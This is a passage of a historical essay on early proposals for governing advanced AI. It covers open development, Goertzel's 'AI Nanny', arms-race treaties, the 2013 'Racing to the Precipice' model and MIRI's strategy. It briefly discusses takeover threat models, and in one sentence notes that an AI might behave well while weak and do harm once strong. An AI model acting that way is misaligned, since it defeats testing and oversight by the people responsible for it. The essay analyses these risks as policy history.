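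Goertzel took a different approach in his everyday work, which he and Pitt defended in their joint paper. They were building OpenCog, an AI project whose code anyone could read and change. They distrusted small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and pointed out that a secret project can also lose control of its work, because its leaders may become corrupt, a member may defect or outsiders may seize it by force. Thousands of people can look for mistakes in an open project, but a terrorist could also copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt thought terrorists had so far rarely had the skill to turn published science into working weapons, but admitted that nobody could say how long this would remain true.

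Goertzel and Pitt also wanted developers to hurry. Programming tools and computers were improving every year, so the same ideas would produce a powerful AI more slowly in 2012 than in 2022, leaving more time for ethical theory to catch up. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that cheaper computing was a reason to build Friendly AI soon, and Goertzel and Pitt reached a similar conclusion without expecting a guarantee of Friendliness. But starting early helps only if people use the extra time to work on ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt complained that funders and researchers were giving it little attention.

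The Singularity Institute had co-founded OpenCog, but by 2012, they reported, it preferred closed development.

### How the proposals treat a defector

| Proposal | Who has to cooperate | What someone watches | What happens to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy's relinquishment | Nearly all scientists and governments | Researchers watch their own work | Very little, beyond the shame of breaking an oath |
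| Hughes's global regulation | The powerful states, and firms that open their laboratories | Computer networks, laboratories and scientific publications | Sanctions, and in the last resort military force |
| McGinnis's grants | One rich government | Projects that apply for money | No grant, and perhaps defeat by a funded project |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | The strongest governments, or one party acting alone | Almost everything | The Nanny stops the project |
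| Goertzel and Pitt's open development | Enough programmers to keep the open project competitive | The project's code | Nothing directly, though other AIs might restrain a rogue one |

Only Hughes's agencies and the Nanny come close to passing Sotala and Yampolskiy's test, and both need enormous power. McGinnis's plan needs the least cooperation but does nothing about defectors until a funded AI can deal with them. Open development has the same weakness, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that a community of AIs could not restrain a member that went through a hard takeoff.

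These were a small part of the proposals made by 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals for society as a whole into doing nothing, integrating AIs into society, regulating research, merging people with machines, and giving up the research. They also covered ways to confine an AI or design a safe one, and cited more than 300 sources. They counted regulation among the most promising options for the medium term, along with merging with machines, confinement, AIs that only answer questions, and AIs with built-in weaknesses in their motivation. Sotala worked at MIRI, so regulation now had a supporter inside the organisation that Hibbard had criticised for ignoring it.

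### Why they had so little effect

Few people would have come across all of these proposals. Hughes's chapter appeared in a textbook on nanotechnology, and McGinnis published in the online companion to a law review. Goertzel wrote for *H+ Magazine*, and his paper with Pitt appeared in a journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Hughes directed. McGinnis remarked that legal scholars had paid little attention to AI, and cited a 1992 article on whether an AI could act as a trustee as an interesting exception. Hughes looked for cybersecurity experts discussing future threats from AI and found very few.

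The proposals also had no organised group behind them. Hughes judged that Joy's article had barely affected policy but had strengthened the movement against biotechnology and nanotechnology. That movement already included groups such as ETC, which demanded a halt to nanotechnology research until someone had investigated its safety. Campaigners could point to genetically modified crops in fields and tiny particles in products. Machine superintelligence had no victims and no product to boycott, and no industry stood to profit from preventing it. Hughes noted that drug companies had avoided even a multibillion-dollar American programme to buy vaccines against biological weapons, because they doubted that it would pay.

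AI researchers were the obvious people to call for rules, but many of them did not expect the danger and so had little reason to. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a presidential panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the panel was sceptical overall about the risk from AGI but thought more research would be valuable. The American judge Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait while people gathered more information, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about AGI an "imprudent pastime" that distracted from more immediate threats.

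Sotala and Yampolskiy answered by comparing AGI to asteroids. On a fairly high estimate, an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation hits the Earth every 100,000 years, a chance of about 0.1% per century, and governments still think the problem worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered AGI within a century much more likely than that. This is a good argument for research, which the AAAI panel had already accepted was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a legislature should act before anyone knows what the machines will look like.

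The people who did expect the danger had heard at least some of these ideas. Hughes opened his talk at the Summit by joking that some of the audience apparently hated public policy. He mocked the hope that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve all the world's problems, and predicted that his listeners would roll their eyes and tell him an AI would turn itself into a god in 3.5 seconds. If they were right, he said, people should talk about how to prevent that.

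His listeners could also have found support for their view among the outsiders. Goertzel, Pitt, McGinnis and Hughes all rejected Joy's ban, and they mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that AI research was too small and too easy to hide for inspectors to find. McGinnis thought AI could be built in a garage, Hughes thought there was no facility to inspect, and Goertzel and Pitt thought that a country breaking a ban on AI would be much harder to catch than one testing nuclear bombs. Hibbard was the exception, because he proposed controlling the chips. Hughes came close to this idea when he described a proposal by the biologist George Church to register every machine that makes DNA and sell them only to approved laboratories. He also told the Summit about the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, under which some forty countries restrict exports of supercomputers and certain software. But he cited it to show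 that governments could control dangerous software, and did not suggest using it to find out who was building AI.

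## What did early work on AI arms races and treaties conclude?

In 2007 Hughes told the Singularity Summit about states that had agreed to restrict exports of supercomputers. Over the next six years, a few people in and around the Singularity Institute studied whether states could make an agreement about AI itself. Carl Shulman, who became a research fellow at the Institute, wrote about the question in 2009 and returned to it in 2011 with Stuart Armstrong, who later worked at FHI. Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom then built a mathematical model of an AI race. They took the intelligence explosion seriously and thought governments might compete to set it off. They concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to enforce.

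### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds. Several writers had wanted regulation to slow AI down, so that people would have time to make it safe. Believers in the Singularity had replied that regulation would fail because countries compete, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

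The nuclear record is also better than those believers suggested. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons from nuclear inspections for AI treaties, all but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. A few states acquired them anyway, so this record supports treaties only if people can survive some cheating.

In a 2011 extended abstract for a book about the Singularity, Shulman and Armstrong contrasted drones with an intelligence explosion. They thought drones would not upset the balance between great powers, because a state that was slightly behind could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones, but that an intelligence explosion might. A state could launch an "AI Manhattan Project", gain a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and use it to speed up research. A rival a few months behind would then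 lag by many generations of technology, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons.

Gaps between competitors have been long enough for this before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the gaps might have been longer without Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and British participation in it. But software is easier to copy than a plutonium plant, and a rival that stole the leader's program would catch up immediately. Shulman and Armstrong knew that their argument depended on whether a project would grow faster than its discoveries spread.

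A nuclear bomb is dangerous mainly when somebody uses it, whereas AI might cause a catastrophe during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations made this look extremely unlikely, and a formal analysis confirmed that it was only after the tests. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to the whole world.

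Everyone would share the risk of an AI accident, but the winner of a race would keep most of the benefits. Giving an AI more computing power would speed up progress but also make it too fast for people to supervise in detail. Testing might not reveal the danger, because an AI could behave well while weak and do harm once strong. Shulman and Armstrong expected the states most optimistic or careless about the risk to be the most likely to lead.

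This gave states a strong reason to agree. But AI could also improve health and increase wealth, and Shulman and Armstrong thought governments would give up these benefits only on strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. They preferred an agreement to develop AI more slowly, with stricter precautions and shared benefits.

Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI project needed only skilled people and computers, so checking compliance with a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both in every participating country. They also feared that a state that cheated and secretly set off an intelligence explosion would be too strong to punish.

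In his book *Singularity Rising*, which he quoted in a LessWrong discussion, the economist James Miller imagined how such monitoring might fail. An American president considers proposing that the United States and China monitor each other's AI programmes. But the Chinese programme has only twenty software engineers, the American one is also small, and each side could build a fake programme for the other to watch. The president orders the American team to proceed quickly.

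Shulman and Armstrong hoped that AI might make enforcement easier. If early systems caused no catastrophe but gave some states a decisive advantage, those states could use the systems to enforce safety rules and "go slow" from then on. The result would be close to a singleton, and the plan leaves the most dangerous part of the race without rules. It also fails if one of the early systems causes a catastrophe.

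### When would a government leave a private project alone?

Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes mainly about reducing suffering, thought it fairly likely that governments would control AI development or work closely with a company such as Google. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), he argued that unless the armed forces of powerful countries were "very naive", they would not let private AI research continue indefinitely. He thought the American military would eventually confiscate private projects if it wasn't already secretly ahead of them.

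He listed three cases in which this would not happen. An AI might improve itself too suddenly for anyone to see it coming. The developers might stay hidden for long enough, although better surveillance would make this harder. Or they might move to a country where nobody could seize their work, although he expected other governments to try to prevent this, as they do with terrorism. A commenter on the LessWrong version added that governments might overlook AI until it was too late, since most of them were still noticing the internet.

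The small-team scenario combines Tomasik's first two cases. Yudkowsky had considered this scenario likely, but Tomasik saw both cases as exceptions. Anyone who agreed with Tomasik had good reason to think about governments, even if they expected an intelligence explosion.

Tomasik expected hostility between countries to make the outcome worse by encouraging each side to skimp on safety and by leading the AI to serve fewer people's values. He thought Americans in a cold war would object to including the Chinese in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that acts on what humanity would want if it knew more. A perfect version might eventually count Chinese wishes even if it started with only Americans, but he did not expect this of a cruder system, such as an ordinary vote.

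He nevertheless thought a race between two governments could be better than one among a dozen private developers. Two governments can negotiate, and they usually meet again, which gives each a reason to keep its word. In the invented arms-race scores used earlier, each state gets 3 a round if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose each state holds back until the other cheats, then races from then on. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, holding back scores an expected 6 in total (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …), while cheating scores 5 (4 at once, then 0.5 + 0.25 + …). If the chance is only 20%, cheating scores more, 4.25 against 3.75. A sudden jump that ends the game is therefore very bad for treaties, because the cheat never faces the other side again.

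Tomasik collected mixed historical evidence. He quoted the political scientist Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no arms agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and could achieve while the agreement lasted. But Tomasik also counted the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. The Soviet Union had secretly broken the biological weapons ban, so his list is better evidence that states will agree to ban a class of weapons than that they will all comply.

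### A mathematical model of a race

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong promised a formal model, and in October 2013 FHI published one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013). MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, said in its announcement that Shulman had contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow there. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful.

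Each team has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning with an AI that works is worth 1. A rival winning with an AI that works is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

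The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with caution. If two teams both choose complete safety and one then drops all its precautions, that team's chance of finishing first rises from 50% to only about 60% when μ is 10, but to 100% when μ is 1 or less.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Since the teams are all in the same position, they will settle on a common safety level *s* that none of them wants to leave. To find *s*, imagine one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

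- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The cut therefore gains the team ε*se*/μ.
- The team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The gain and the cost balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*ne*).

In equilibrium, the teams choose a safety level *s* of μ/(*ne*), or complete safety (*s* = 1) if μ/(*ne*) is more than 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*.

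With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2 when there are two teams, and the risk of disaster is 50%. When there are five teams, each chooses *s* = 1/5, and the risk is 80%.

Two teams can get to 50% through a series of small cuts in safety. If both start at complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning with an AI that works. If one lowers its safety to 0.99, it wins about 51% of the time, and its chance of winning with a working AI rises to about 50.5%. The other team has the same reason to cut, so both keep cutting until their safety reaches one half. At that point a win ends in disaster half the time, and a slightly better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added risk. Each team's chance of winning with a working AI has by then fallen to 25%, so both are worse off than if neither had cut.

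By the same formula, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, and halving the enmity between those two lowers it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They summed this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They had less hope of changing μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but proposed steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. When skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is one in which no team takes precautions.

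### Why more information raises the danger

The result that surprised them concerns what the teams know. The risks below come from putting numbers into their three formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
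| 2 teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own skill will take more risk if it is weak. In a two-team race with *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level of half its skill, if its skill is at most 2. When μ is 1, even the most skilled team possible chooses 0.5, the level every team would choose if it didn't know its own skill, and weaker teams choose less.

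When every team knows every team's skill, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader's skill is 0.3 above the runner-up's and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing 0.49, and would prefer that to losing. If the leader chose 0.3, the runner-up would have to give up all precautions just to draw level, which would gain it nothing. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, the size of its lead.

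Which kind of knowledge is safer depends on the level of enmity and the differences in skill. When both are small, the race is safer if every team knows everything than if each knows only about itself, as in the last row. Extra teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins a large race. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, the risk is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

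In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to a state in which no team knows its own skill. Organisations knew what money and knowledge they had, but not how hard AI would be to build. They would presumably learn this as they got closer, and in the model, knowing it would increase the risk just as the race became serious.

Although inspectors collect information, the result is a weak argument against inspection. The information in the model is about skill, and inspectors enforcing a safety agreement would mainly need to know about precautions. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, so they can use what they learn only to compete. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs, and suggested that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

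### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues said one could refine the model by making the teams' knowledge imprecise, varying the enmity between pairs of teams, adding uncertainty about safety levels, or letting the race unfold over time. But they thought the simple version was enough to give useful insights.

More seriously, the model assumes that every team understands the danger perfectly. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong had worried that the most optimistic competitor might take the lead because it underestimated the risk. The model also lets any team choose complete safety if it is willing to go more slowly. Yudkowsky complained that nobody knew how to build a Friendly AI at any speed. If he was right, the best available *s* might be far below 1 even without a race.

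The model also has no government. In 2017 a LessWrong reader asked Armstrong, in a discussion of *AI arms race*, about adding one as an extra parameter. As a crude version, suppose a law forces two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, to keep their safety at 0.9 or higher. Both would choose exactly 0.9. The risk would fall from 50% to 10%, and each team would be as likely to win as before, because the law slows them equally.

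If one team secretly ignores the law but understands the danger, its best choice is a safety level of about 0.75. It wins about 64% of the time, and the overall risk is about 20%, much lower than in a race without a law. But if the team thinks there is no danger and takes no precautions, it wins more than 99% of the time, and a disaster is almost certain. Yudkowsky's case against relying on laws is therefore strong if the cheaters don't believe in the danger, and much weaker if they are only greedy or afraid of a rival.

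*AI and Society* published the paper in 2016 under the same title. Some later writers on rivalry between states have questioned the 2013 model's assumption that the first team to finish would dominate. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it mainly spreads destructive power, being first matters less and the reason to skimp on safety is weaker, but a treaty would have to cover more parties.

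Peaceful and military AI are also still difficult to separate. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, criticised both the United States and China for treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, when it is a general-purpose technology. It also argued that China, being behind, would gain from slowing everyone else down while it tried to catch up. This warning is fair if one side intends to break the treaty.

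Yet nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University. It called such agreements fragile because nothing slows their collapse when trust runs out. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong assumed that an AI agreement would need very intrusive checks, which makes sense if one undetected violation could be fatal. An agreement with weaker checks would be useful only against smaller dangers.

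### Why no governance programme followed

Armstrong and colleagues ended by suggesting that their model might help people plan and regulate AI development. They didn't propose a law or an agency, and most of the organisations that would later hire people to work on AI regulation did not yet exist.

Some people used the prospect of an arms race as an argument against regulation. LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk* counts McGinnis among them. The philosopher David Chalmers heard similar reasoning when he discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. In a passage quoted by Tomasik, Chalmers reported their consensus that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because this would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

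Some people also worried that talking to governments would start the race. A friend told Tomasik that if officials took the idea seriously, they might start racing sooner and leave less time for work on Friendly AI. Tomasik consulted people in two private conversations before posting his essay on LessWrong. The commenter who thought governments might overlook AI added that people should probably encourage them to overlook it. Others in the discussion distrusted governments' aims, and one thought a state would order its AI to build a superweapon or control its citizens.

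Tomasik decided that speaking openly carried little risk, because films had already made the basic idea of super-powerful AI familiar. Governments also could not work out how to verify an agreement without knowing what technology they were dealing with. If governments started decades before strong AI was feasible, they would have time to find out whether negotiation worked before falling far behind. This was a good reason for MIRI and FHI, as well as governments, to start early.

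But Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's had a higher expected value than work on international cooperation, and he recommended funding cooperation mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

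## Was the scenario the real cause of the neglect?

Tomasik's advice to donors doesn't fit the simplest explanation of why so few people worked on AI governance, that they expected one small team to make a sudden breakthrough and so saw no use for laws and treaties. He thought governments would probably step in first, but he still leaned towards MIRI's kind of research.

Other causes may have mattered as much as the scenario. The early thinkers may have distrusted governments, avoided political subjects out of habit, lacked money and contacts, feared that publicity would speed up AI, or left the work to others. One person could have had several of these reasons. Comparing people who had one reason but not another, and checking which reason came first, can help separate them.

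### "Just go do it"

The best evidence that the scenario mattered comes from Yudkowsky. In October 2013, he and Muehlhauser explained MIRI's plans to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript is Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

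Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling Friendly AI and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was "just go do it". He could have thought this for many reasons, but he later said he would have been "much more optimistic" about civilisation coping if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last, that people could plot on charts. Instead he expected the worst problems to appear only after an AI had begun improving itself very fast, when there would be no time to learn from them.

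This comes close to saying that the scenario caused his pessimism, but he had another reason. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought governments could understand the list as far as engineered viruses.

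Amodei replied that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns, and that NASA took asteroids seriously. These are fair examples of officials acting on a technical danger, though both dangers are on the easy side of Yudkowsky's line. Yudkowsky's two reasons are also connected. Politicians would learn about AI from a series of small disasters without anyone having to explain the theory, so his low opinion of their understanding mattered most if there were no such disasters.

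Yudkowsky estimated that an AI without goals of its own, which would only answer questions, might take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser then remarked that many safer approaches would be possible if they could convince the whole world to stop building AI. By Yudkowsky's own estimate, a long political delay would have made new designs possible, but nobody took up Muehlhauser's remark.

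### People who don't fit

The scenario alone did not decide whether people ignored governments. Some people who took a sudden jump seriously ignored governments and others looked to them, and the same was true of people who did not take it seriously.

| | Studied or proposed government action | Doubted that laws or bans would work |
|---|---|---|
| Took a sudden jump seriously | Shulman, Armstrong, Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
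| Argued without relying on a sudden jump | Hibbard, Hughes | McGinnis |

Shulman and Armstrong studied treaties because they took the intelligence explosion seriously. McGinnis's case against bans depends on AI research being cheap but not on AI arriving suddenly.

The small-team scenario therefore combined two ideas, a hard takeoff and AI research that needed little hardware, and either one could discourage people from pursuing regulation. Hughes, Goertzel and Pitt shared McGinnis's doubts about finding small projects, so outside the Institute the belief that AI would need little hardware may have discouraged regulation more than the belief in a hard takeoff.

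FHI is another awkward case. In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of Muehlhauser's series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, one of its researchers reported that colleagues didn't accept that AI would inevitably improve itself explosively and take over, and that their estimates were closer to 50% than to 100%. The researcher recalled probabilities of 20–80% for separate steps, such as AI arriving this century and then going "foom", and an overall risk of about 10–20%. Three steps at 50% each, for example, give 12.5%.

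Suppose that policy work is useless if there is a sudden jump and worth some fixed amount if there isn't. A 50% chance of a jump then halves the value of the work, whereas a 95% chance cuts it to a twentieth. Someone nearly certain of a jump could reasonably ignore policy, but FHI's estimates would only justify cutting policy work by about half. Something else must explain why FHI did so little before 2014.

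### Distrust of government

If distrust of government was the real cause, the same people should have opposed regulation in fields where nobody expected a sudden jump. Yudkowsky did so to some extent. He once argued that people have historically been too cautious about technology, because regulation causes many unnoticed deaths while a lack of regulation causes a few visible ones. The unnoticed deaths include those of patients waiting for officials to approve a drug.

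His early wish for AI to arrive before nanotechnological weapons also gave him a reason to dislike delay. On that view, a government that slowed AI down would have been dangerous even if it understood AI perfectly, whether the builders were a small team or a whole industry.

Critics in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways of doing good, have since blamed the neglect on the libertarian outlook of the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the people worried about AI lived. But they were giving an impression rather than survey results, and libertarian views were also a reason to oppose the Institute's own plan. One defender of that plan told Hanson that an attraction to libertarianism was by far the main reason people disagreed with it, because a "single control system" sounded too evil to them. The Foresight writers who later argued for voluntary dealings rejected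 a singleton even though they expected a sudden takeoff. Although libertarianism can explain why someone disliked regulation, it can't easily explain why they would want one machine to police the world.

By 2013 MIRI, Muehlhauser's organisation, was also collecting evidence about governments. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports what Jonah Sinick found when MIRI asked him to study how officials had dealt with comparable dangers. It compares each case with AGI on six points, including whether the threat was unfamiliar, whether it needed global cooperation, and whether policy-makers had strong personal reasons to solve it.

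They thought climate change was a poor comparison because its harm would fall mostly on poor people in poor countries and not on the officials themselves. The 2008 financial crisis was a closer match. Officials had ignored the regulator Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some of the risks weren't any agency's responsibility. Sinick concluded that the crisis was a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would handle AI well. He also thought policy-makers had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban missile crisis, when their own lives were at stake.

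The evidence was mixed. Governments may have acted surprisingly fast when scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. But Sinick's account of the financial crisis rested on one book, and he had summarised only the first 100 pages of another book, on ozone. MIRI's approach was more careful than simple prejudice against government, since it said it could not yet draw confident conclusions and had promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange.

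The study's purpose was narrower than its title suggests, however. MIRI wanted to know how much effort to put into AI risk compared with other concerns, since its work would be less needed if governments were likely to cope. MIRI was forecasting how well policy-makers would do, and the published findings did not consider how anyone could help them do better. Muehlhauser later kept collecting relevant passages from audiobooks in his spare time, but did not analyse them.

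### The habit of avoiding politics

In an essay for the blog that preceded LessWrong, Yudkowsky called politics "the mind-killer". He argued that individuals should apply their reasoning to politics, but that it was a terrible subject for learning or discussing rational thought unless everyone was already rational. He asked writers to avoid needless attacks on political parties, but said he didn't want them to be apolitical. Some members of the community later complained that readers had turned this into a rule against political topics altogether.

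The dates suggest that the scenario was not the original cause. Yudkowsky published his objections to AI laws in 2001 and wrote the essay sometime between 2006 and 2009. The essay also did not stop everyone from writing about governance. Tomasik posted his argument about arms races on LessWrong in 2013, and Muehlhauser's series there raised questions about governments in its first instalment.

The introduction to *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists 25 sample questions, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how people worried about extinction should deal with governments and corporations, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could go slowly. None mentions a law, a treaty or a regulator. One is whether researchers could work on Friendly AI on a seastead, a settlement at sea beyond the reach of any government.

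The FHI researcher responded to that question by asking, "How is this relevant?" The researcher argued that if governments cared enough about AI for the location to matter, people would already be taking the danger seriously, and a small group at sea would probably not be the one to build AI. This is a strong reply, because a plan to escape governments makes sense only if they are paying attention, in which case they might be worth persuading. But the researcher didn't expect persuasion to be easy, and answered "Very" when asked how hard it would be to stabilise the world.

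The habit may have made readers less interested in the politics of AI, but Muehlhauser was not avoiding the subject. He wanted to know which actions would help, and in 2012 he had not settled on any government policy to ask for. His essay *AI: The Problem with Solutions* recommended donating to research organisations such as MIRI and FHI, and persuading AI researchers, philanthropists and "people in positions of influence" to take safety seriously.

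### Money and standing

The Institute was poor and, for a long time, badly organised. A $100,000 donation from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, in February 2006 was a major event in its history. It published its first strategic plan and set up its first donor database only after Muehlhauser took over in 2011. In March 2012 it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers that year than it had from 2001 to 2011 combined.

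An organisation like this could not have run a national campaign. But its lack of money better explains why it did so little overall than why it chose one kind of work over another. It had enough money to run a Singularity Summit every year from 2006, which gave it access to business, academic and cultural leaders. A policy researcher would have cost about as much as any other researcher.

A lack of standing was a more serious obstacle, even for FHI, which was part of Oxford University. The FHI researcher listed "getting us in contact with policy makers" among the ways donors could help most. Asked about dealing with governments and corporations, the researcher began "Beggars can't be choosers" and said that, for the moment, people would have to persuade these institutions and give away any useful safety information. Both answers suggest that the researcher thought government mattered.

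Yudkowsky tended to expect rejection. In the 2013 conversation he recalled how the physicist Leo Szilard had won over Enrico Fermi and then Albert Einstein, whose letter got President Roosevelt's attention, but he thought this wouldn't work any more. He also said that much of his strategy came from his belief that the Foresight Institute had tried to engage academics about nanotechnology and failed. Amodei drew a different lesson because he found Foresight's technical arguments unconvincing. If he was right, the failure was weak evidence of what would happen to someone with better arguments.

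Some of this pessimism was untested. After the AAAI panel expressed scepticism about an intelligence explosion, Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had neither asked its members for their reasons nor submitted a short version of his own case to standard journals. Yudkowsky replied that senior AI researchers would ignore him unless he made a huge effort, and probably even if he did. He may have been right, but he had little experience of trying. He expected politicians to listen only to people they recognised as leaders in AI, so without those researchers he had little hope of reaching a government.

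### Fear of speeding up AI

Between 2005 and 2007 Yudkowsky and a few colleagues worked on technical problems, including designs for general AI. They published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AI before making corresponding progress on safety. Muehlhauser told the critics in 2013 that one of their real disagreements was whether people could do most of the work in public, since somebody might use knowledge about Friendly AI to build a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky added that only a tenth of the work was specifying the AI's goals, and that the other nine tenths, building the rest of the AI to an unusually strict standard, would help anyone who wanted to build AI.

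This is a good reason to keep a design secret, but it doesn't apply to a proposed licensing law, which reveals nothing about how to build a mind. The Institute also sought publicity through its summits and Yudkowsky's blog.

The fear does explain some reluctance to approach governments. Karnofsky thought it was not that hard to win powerful people's support by warning that a technology could affect national security. Yudkowsky suspected that they would support the wrong thing. He thought recognised AI leaders might get a $100 million project by telling politicians that the country needed AI to fend off terrorists, but it was less clear to him that anyone could interest politicians in Friendly AI. His worry was reasonable, but it was also a reason to prepare a better message before somebody else made the military case to politicians. FHI's researcher saw little advantage in restricting discussion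 of most open problems and worried mainly about publicity that made the field look like one for cranks.

### Who was supposed to do it?

In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser says that MIRI had spent most of its history on work such as strategy research, building a community and training people to reason better. By 2013, he says, other groups were doing these things, and he names the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning skills), the Centre for Effective Altruism and FHI. He had moved from favouring strategy to favouring technical research at the beginning of 2013.

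Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky now agreed on what MIRI should do, but not entirely on why. Muehlhauser said he spread his expectations over a wider range of futures than Yudkowsky did. He accepted as reasonable the objection that a non-profit was unlikely to build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and elsewhere he called its chances "pretty slim". He chose technical work partly because nobody else would do it, and because it attracted more capable people and more interest from academics. He also thought some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI. So the director of the organisation most closely associated with the small-team plan had reasons to put technical research first that did not depend on believing in that plan.

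This division of labour was sensible for one small organisation, but neither it nor the list of other groups can explain the lack of work on governance before 2013. In this circle, strategy mostly meant deciding what to research and whom to persuade. Muehlhauser could hand that over to FHI, but MIRI had no programme of drafting laws or talking to officials to hand over. Only a year earlier, FHI's researcher had been asking for introductions to policy-makers.

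### Was it neglect?

For Yudkowsky, the scenario probably mattered most. It explains why he wanted one careful team to finish first, and he said that gradual disasters would have made him more hopeful. But his doubts about legislators and his early wish for speed would have put him off regulation even without it. At FHI, the expectation of a sudden jump can account for perhaps half of the missing governance work. A shortage of contacts and a long list of other dangers to study, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, may account for much of the rest. For Muehlhauser's decision in 2013, the scenario seems to have mattered less than what MIRI could do well.

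"Neglect" is therefore an odd word for Yudkowsky's position on laws, which he had considered and rejected in print, sometimes at great length. The word better fits his treatment of proposals to control hardware, because he concentrated on the goals in Hibbard's draft regulation and barely examined its chip controls. FHI and the Institute's arms-race researchers did study governance, but they were few and produced little that a legislator could have used. Under Muehlhauser, MIRI asked some of the right questions and then prioritized others.

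"Neglect" best describes the many people around them who never considered the alternatives. When Sotala and Yampolskiy shared a draft of their survey of responses to AGI risk, they wrote that before starting it they had not met anyone who was familiar with all the proposals. Most of the circle had probably not heard of Hughes's inspectors or McGinnis's grants, so they couldn't have considered and rejected them.

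## When did AI-risk groups turn to governance, and what moved them?

In 2013 Muehlhauser named FHI among the groups that could take over work on strategy, but FHI had done little on governance by then. By 2018 it housed a research centre devoted to the subject. The change came in steps, most of them documented, so we can date them and see what reasons people gave.

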